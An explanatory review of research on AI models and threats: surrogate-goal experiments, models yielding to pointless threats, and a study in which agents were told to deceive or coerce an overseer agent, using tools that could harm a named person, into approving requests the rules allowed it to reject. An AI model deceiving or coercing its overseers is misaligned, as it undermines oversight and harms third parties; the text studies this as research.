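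A renegotiation program adds a step that computes what the two original programs would do. If the result is wasteful and the other program will accept the same improvement, it switches to that improvement. Otherwise it does what the original program would have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that adding this step never lowers a party's expected payoff if that party expects nobody to punish a willingness to renegotiate. The two owners could have used it to meet in the third slot.

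The parties still have to agree on an improvement, which could start the quarrel again. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly address this by letting each program name a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program. If the parties are also sure that nobody will punish particular additions to these sets, each has reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both of them a minimum payoff. Each party's minimum is the least it gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other. The minimum is 1 in the scheduling example, and in Chicken it would be −1, the payoff from giving way to a driver who goes straight, instead of −100.

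So the two AGIs with rival ideas of fairness could avoid the worst of their war without first agreeing on who is right. But they would need to read each other's code accurately, and each would need to include the extra step before committing.

### Teaching language models to care about burned money

Oesterheld and colleagues say that theirs is the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They had GPT-4 draft scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand until they had 101. In one, a fraudulent company wants David, who runs a restaurant, to buy a place in its business directory. Each scenario has three threats. In the default threat, the company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate threat, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. In the third, it threatens to spend the money on something pointless, such as baking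 pineapple pizzas.

For each scenario, the researchers asked a model 20 times whether the target should give in. If a model gave in to the default threat 14 times out of 20 before it had the surrogate goal, it should give in to the surrogate threat about as often afterwards. It should respond to everything else as before.

They compared three main methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.

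The second method used three separate prompts. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, the model was given a fresh prompt to rewrite the scenario, replacing that threat with the corresponding ordinary one. The model then responded to the rewritten scenario under a third prompt that didn't mention surrogate goals. Keeping the steps separate matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in. In a variation, the researchers trained a model to do the rewriting.

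The third method was fine-tuning, or further training on examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one version, they took the model's own responses to default threats and trained it to give the same responses to surrogate threats. In another, the responses came from GPT-4, and in a third, GPT-4's responses discussed surrogate goals explicitly. In all versions, they also trained the model to turn down pointless threats. The model was trained to imitate example responses, so it received no feedback from the results of yielding or refusing.

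For a harder test, the researchers trained on 69 scenarios in which carrying out the threat would be immoral and tested on 32 in which it wouldn't be. They drew no separate conclusion from this test.

With twenty answers per scenario, the comparison is noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of giving in to either kind of threat, the two observed rates will typically differ by about 16 percentage points by chance. The researchers therefore squared the difference in each scenario, subtracted the part they expected from chance, and averaged the results over scenarios. A true average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

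By this measure, fine-tuning came closest to the intended behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models, though GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the more powerful GPT-4. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to default threats almost unchanged, while the simple prompt altered them.

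An agent that cares about burned money might try to protect money even when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, such as a bush fire threatening a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the model's choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5 points if the model reasoned step by step and by more than 10 if it didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

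The researchers also tested whether the methods harmed general abilities in knowledge, mathematics and programming. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus much worse, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but didn't hurt GPT-4. On a test of truthfulness, only the simple prompt lowered scores, and only for a few models. The simple prompt also made GPT-4 far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality.

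Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it has smaller side effects. It treats any scenario without a surrogate threat as if the surrogate goal didn't exist, so it can do harm there only when the first step makes a mistake.

All these models belong to the generation of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the results appeared. Newer models may follow the simple prompt better. However, researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background.

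### How the models behaved before any training

The researchers found two problems in preliminary experiments, before they had given the models a surrogate goal. The first was that some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Such a model passes the main test trivially, because it treats both kinds of threat alike by refusing both. Oesterheld and colleagues say it's unclear whether never giving in is a reasonable strategy.

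The second was that models sometimes gave in to pointless threats. Even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to default threats. Such a model is easy to exploit, because a threatener doesn't need any means of hurting anyone. For example, he can demand $100 and threaten to bake bread if he isn't paid.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the explanation is the text models first learn from. That text probably contains few pointless threats, and those that look pointless usually aren't. If someone in a story threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread unless he is given $100, he probably has some reason to think that the other person dreads salty bread. A model continuing the story may reasonably predict that the other person will pay. The researchers call this a likely explanation but didn't test it. It does fit how a predictor works. The model treats the threat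 as evidence that the harm is real, so anyone can create that evidence by making a threat.

The researchers wanted varied behaviour, so they wrote a long prompt telling the models to maximise expected utility, always give in to highly effective threats and never give in to silly ones. The yielding they measured therefore partly reflects their instructions. One of the prompt's examples of a silly threat is a threat to waste resources on useless actions, and burning $100 fits that description. A model that also had the simple surrogate-goal prompt therefore had conflicting instructions, which may be one reason that method did badly. The three-step method avoids the conflict because the model that responds never sees the surrogate threat.

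The threats were also fixed texts with no threatener behind them, so the experiment couldn't test whether Alice would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and switch to burning money. The training copied the rate at which a model already gave in, whether or not that rate was wise, so no model learned to refuse from the consequences of refusing. Oesterheld and colleagues propose measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would introduce threateners who adapt.

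They also expect harder cases when the choice isn't just between giving in and not giving in. Bob's agent might respond to hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Threatening newer models

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in May 2025 that "models tend to do better if you threaten them" (quoted in Search Engine Journal). Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, found that neither threatening models nor offering them tips had a meaningful effect on their scores on difficult academic benchmarks. Results on single questions sometimes changed dramatically, but nobody could predict which questions would benefit.

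A threat's failure to improve a model's answers to physics questions isn't evidence that the model resists threats, because it may not know the answers. It is easier to tell whether models yield to threats when they have something they could concede.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested threats between pairs of AI agents running on recent models. They knew of no earlier study of coercion between AI agents specifically. In three of their five environments, one agent asked another, the overseer, to approve something that the rules gave the overseer grounds to reject. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or harm a named person's finances or reputation. The overseer saw the consequences, so the threats could be credible. They ran each combination of models and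 scenario 100 times.

Telling an agent to coerce raised the approval rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 31.2 for deception and 18.9 for persuasion. In runs where the agent attempted coercion and otherwise followed its instructions, the increase was 15.0 points. But the coercing agent could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision, so some of the increase may come from asking again. The runs with attempted coercion may also differ from the rest in other ways, and after allowing for this, the estimated effect of attempting coercion is around 6 points. Overseers never gave an explicit threat as their reason for approving, so it is uncertain how often, if ever, they yielded to threats.

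In another environment, two assistants had up to 12 turns to agree on a meeting time for their users. An assistant that used coercion sometimes got a better meeting time, but more talks then ended without a deal, which largely cancelled the gains. Deception raised the deceiving assistant's average result by almost 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) counts a message as a threat only if the speaker signals that it will make the other side's position worse unless the other side changes its behaviour. "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further" qualifies. Pointing out that the talks may fail, or describing a penalty that the system imposes on both sides, does not. This rule captures much of the difference between a threat and a warning, but unlike the counterfactual test, it doesn't depend on whether the speaker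 would have raised its claim anyway.

### What newer models think of decision theory

A model's views on decision theory might hint at how it would treat a blackmailer who can predict it. In 2024 Oesterheld and others published a dataset, now known as DTBench, of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends, and 130 ask about the model's own attitude. Researchers can score each answer to these 130 as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither.

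More capable models tend to favour EDT. Oesterheld and others found this first, and Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, report that Anthropic found the same when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. This doesn't show that the models are becoming harder to blackmail, since an agent that follows EDT pays in Mechanical Blackmail too. A question on which EDT and FDT agree can't show which of the two a model follows. In a comment on the Opus 4.7 results, Emery Cooper went through 17 questions on which the model didn't fully agree with EDT, and judged that the two theories clearly gave different answers on only three, one of which mentions EDT by name.

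When researchers ask models which decision theory is correct, the answers are more favourable to refusal. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026), which covers an experiment described below, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT in 100 answers out of 100. Both models were stating a view, without having to respond to a letter or risk losing $1,000,000.

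Kundu and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They had nine models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without any mention of similarity, every model but the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With it, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change came by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, when the score was 80%, and then went back to defecting as the score rose to 100%. (Each figure rests on only ten answers.)

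The six models that responded to similarity treated their own choice as a guide to someone else's. Eve and Fiona would each do that with a copy of herself, so the result doesn't show whether a model facing a blackmailer would act more like Eve or Fiona.

Training can also change these views unintentionally. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games against a copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. The researchers sampled 16 attempts at each game, scored each attempt by how it would do on average against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

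If 80% of a large group cooperates, a cooperator averages 0.6 points and a defector 1.6, so training strengthens the reasoning that led to defection. The same happens at any other mixture, because a defector always averages 1 point more than a cooperator. The group's average score therefore falls from 1, when everyone cooperates, towards 0, when everyone defects. Like the standard method in the blackmail game, this training method compares actions while holding the rest of the group's behaviour fixed.

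After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to call CDT the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi called it irrational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in 18 of 20 answers, up from none of 20 before training. The researchers chose a simple setting in which the effect would be easy to produce, and they don't know how large it would be in commercial models, where other training might easily override it. They also didn't test Kimi with threats, though it would pay in Mechanical Blackmail if its new attitude carried over to that problem.
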